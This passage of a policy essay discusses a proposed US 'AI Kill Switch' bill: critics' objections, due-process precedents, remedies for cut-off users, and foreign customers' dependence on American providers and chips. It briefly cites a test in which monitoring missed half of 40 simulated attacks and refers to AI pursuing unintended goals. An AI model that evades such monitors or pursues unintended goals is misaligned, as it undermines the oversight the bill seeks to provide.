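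They also argue that a power designed for cut-offs would be fairer than improvised ones. I think this is the better argument for the bill, since a Homeland Security order would have to be proportionate and a company could challenge it in a named court. The argument would be more convincing if the bill also stopped the government from using export law to get the same result with fewer safeguards.

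Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, expects officials to misuse the power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls it an extraordinarily dangerous capability, particularly over a technology that people use to communicate, and raises the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to the article, Congress abandoned a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" partly for this reason. The worry isn't far-fetched, since a federal judge has since found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company would still need to point to an incident, but that might not be hard with a definition as loose as "a goal that is not intended".

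Thierer's second objection is that companies will do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. This happens in some industries, but it isn't inevitable. Lieu compares the bill to crash testing, and carmakers do advertise crash ratings well above the legal minimum because buyers can look them up. Buyers have no similar way to check how well a provider's shutdown works, and the bill would make that worse by exempting what companies submit to the department from public records requests. Publishing the results of an annual shutdown test would give companies something to compete on.

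He also says American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. The bill's definitions don't exclude foreign companies, but Homeland Security would struggle to enforce an order against a provider with no staff or money in the United States.

Garrett Gross, field security chief at Portnox, which sells access control, objects in the SC Media commentary that a shutdown comes too late, though he calls the bill a reasonable insurance policy for the worst case. Figures on monitoring support his objection, since a shutdown order can't help with an attack that nobody has noticed. In a test of Anthropic's monitoring that Axios cites, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitor caught only eight every time.

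A country can have both better access control and a shutdown law, because they don't compete for the same money or staff. Gross's argument is about which to do first. For a company running its own agents, he is probably right that narrow permissions should come before any law Congress might pass.

### What cut-off users can do

Under Lieu's bill, only the covered company can ask for reconsideration or go to court. The travel company would get just a notice, if practicable. The provider might not challenge the order on the travel company's behalf, especially if the order affected one small customer and the provider wanted to stay on good terms with the department.

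In a similar case, *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court let federal inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately and give the owner a hearing afterwards. The mining law required an answer within five days of a request for temporary relief, the same period as in Lieu's bill. So the government can probably shut down a model before holding a hearing, as long as the hearing follows soon.

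Users are in a weaker position than mine owners. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's approval for public funding, and the residents, who would have to move, demanded a hearing. The Supreme Court refused them one because the withdrawal was aimed at the home and affected them only indirectly. If Homeland Security shut down a whole model, its users would be in much the same position as those residents.

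An order to suspend one named account is different because it targets that customer, who would have a much stronger claim to a hearing. Yet the bill gives the customer no way to ask for one. This is a serious gap in the only part of the bill that depends on identity, where mistaken identity is most likely. A fairly simple remedy would be to give the named customer the same 48 hours to object as the company, along with a short statement of the reasons. Officials could withhold details that would help an attacker.

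The constitution limits the government, not private companies, so it doesn't apply when the provider acts on its own. EU data protection law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Losing a chatbot account might not be significant enough, but a freelancer who loses the tool they work with every day would have a better case.

### Depending on another country's switch

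A hospital in Lyon that uses an American model has even less protection. When writing its rules, Homeland Security would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill doesn't make clear whether that includes infrastructure abroad. The hospital couldn't ask the Secretary to reconsider, and its patients generally can't vote in American elections. The concern isn't only theoretical, since the June directive barred people for being foreign.

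A foreign government can also have a single person cut off from a service. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and he lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it hadn't cut off its services to the court itself. An identity-based switch likewise blocks one person without blocking everyone else. The more precisely a provider can identify its users, the easier it is for a government to have one of them removed.

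Other countries have similar fears about hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to answer questions about possible backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia publicly denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. Such chips would make a shutdown much harder to evade, but they would also give the licence issuer control over every data centre that bought them. The think tank wants the countries with access to such chips to coordinate, but buyers outside the United States would surely ask for a share of the control first.

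Customers abroad can reduce the risk by switching between American providers if an order covers only one company, as in June, but this doesn't help with a wider order. A European provider such as France's Mistral is outside direct American control, although it may still depend on American chips or cloud services. An open model on the hospital's own server is safest, because no foreign government can order a provider to withdraw it, but it will usually be less capable. The hospital might sensibly use the American model for research and paperwork, and keep a weaker one of its own for anything patients can't wait for.

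None of the laws and bills described here would oblige a provider to keep serving anyone. The Commission can make a provider withdraw a model from Europe, but if the US government orders the provider to stop serving European customers, the AI Act gives the Commission no power to make it continue. Allied governments could at least agree to give notice. Unless a delay would be dangerous, an order affecting foreign hospitals or power grids could take effect after a week, giving them time to switch to a backup.
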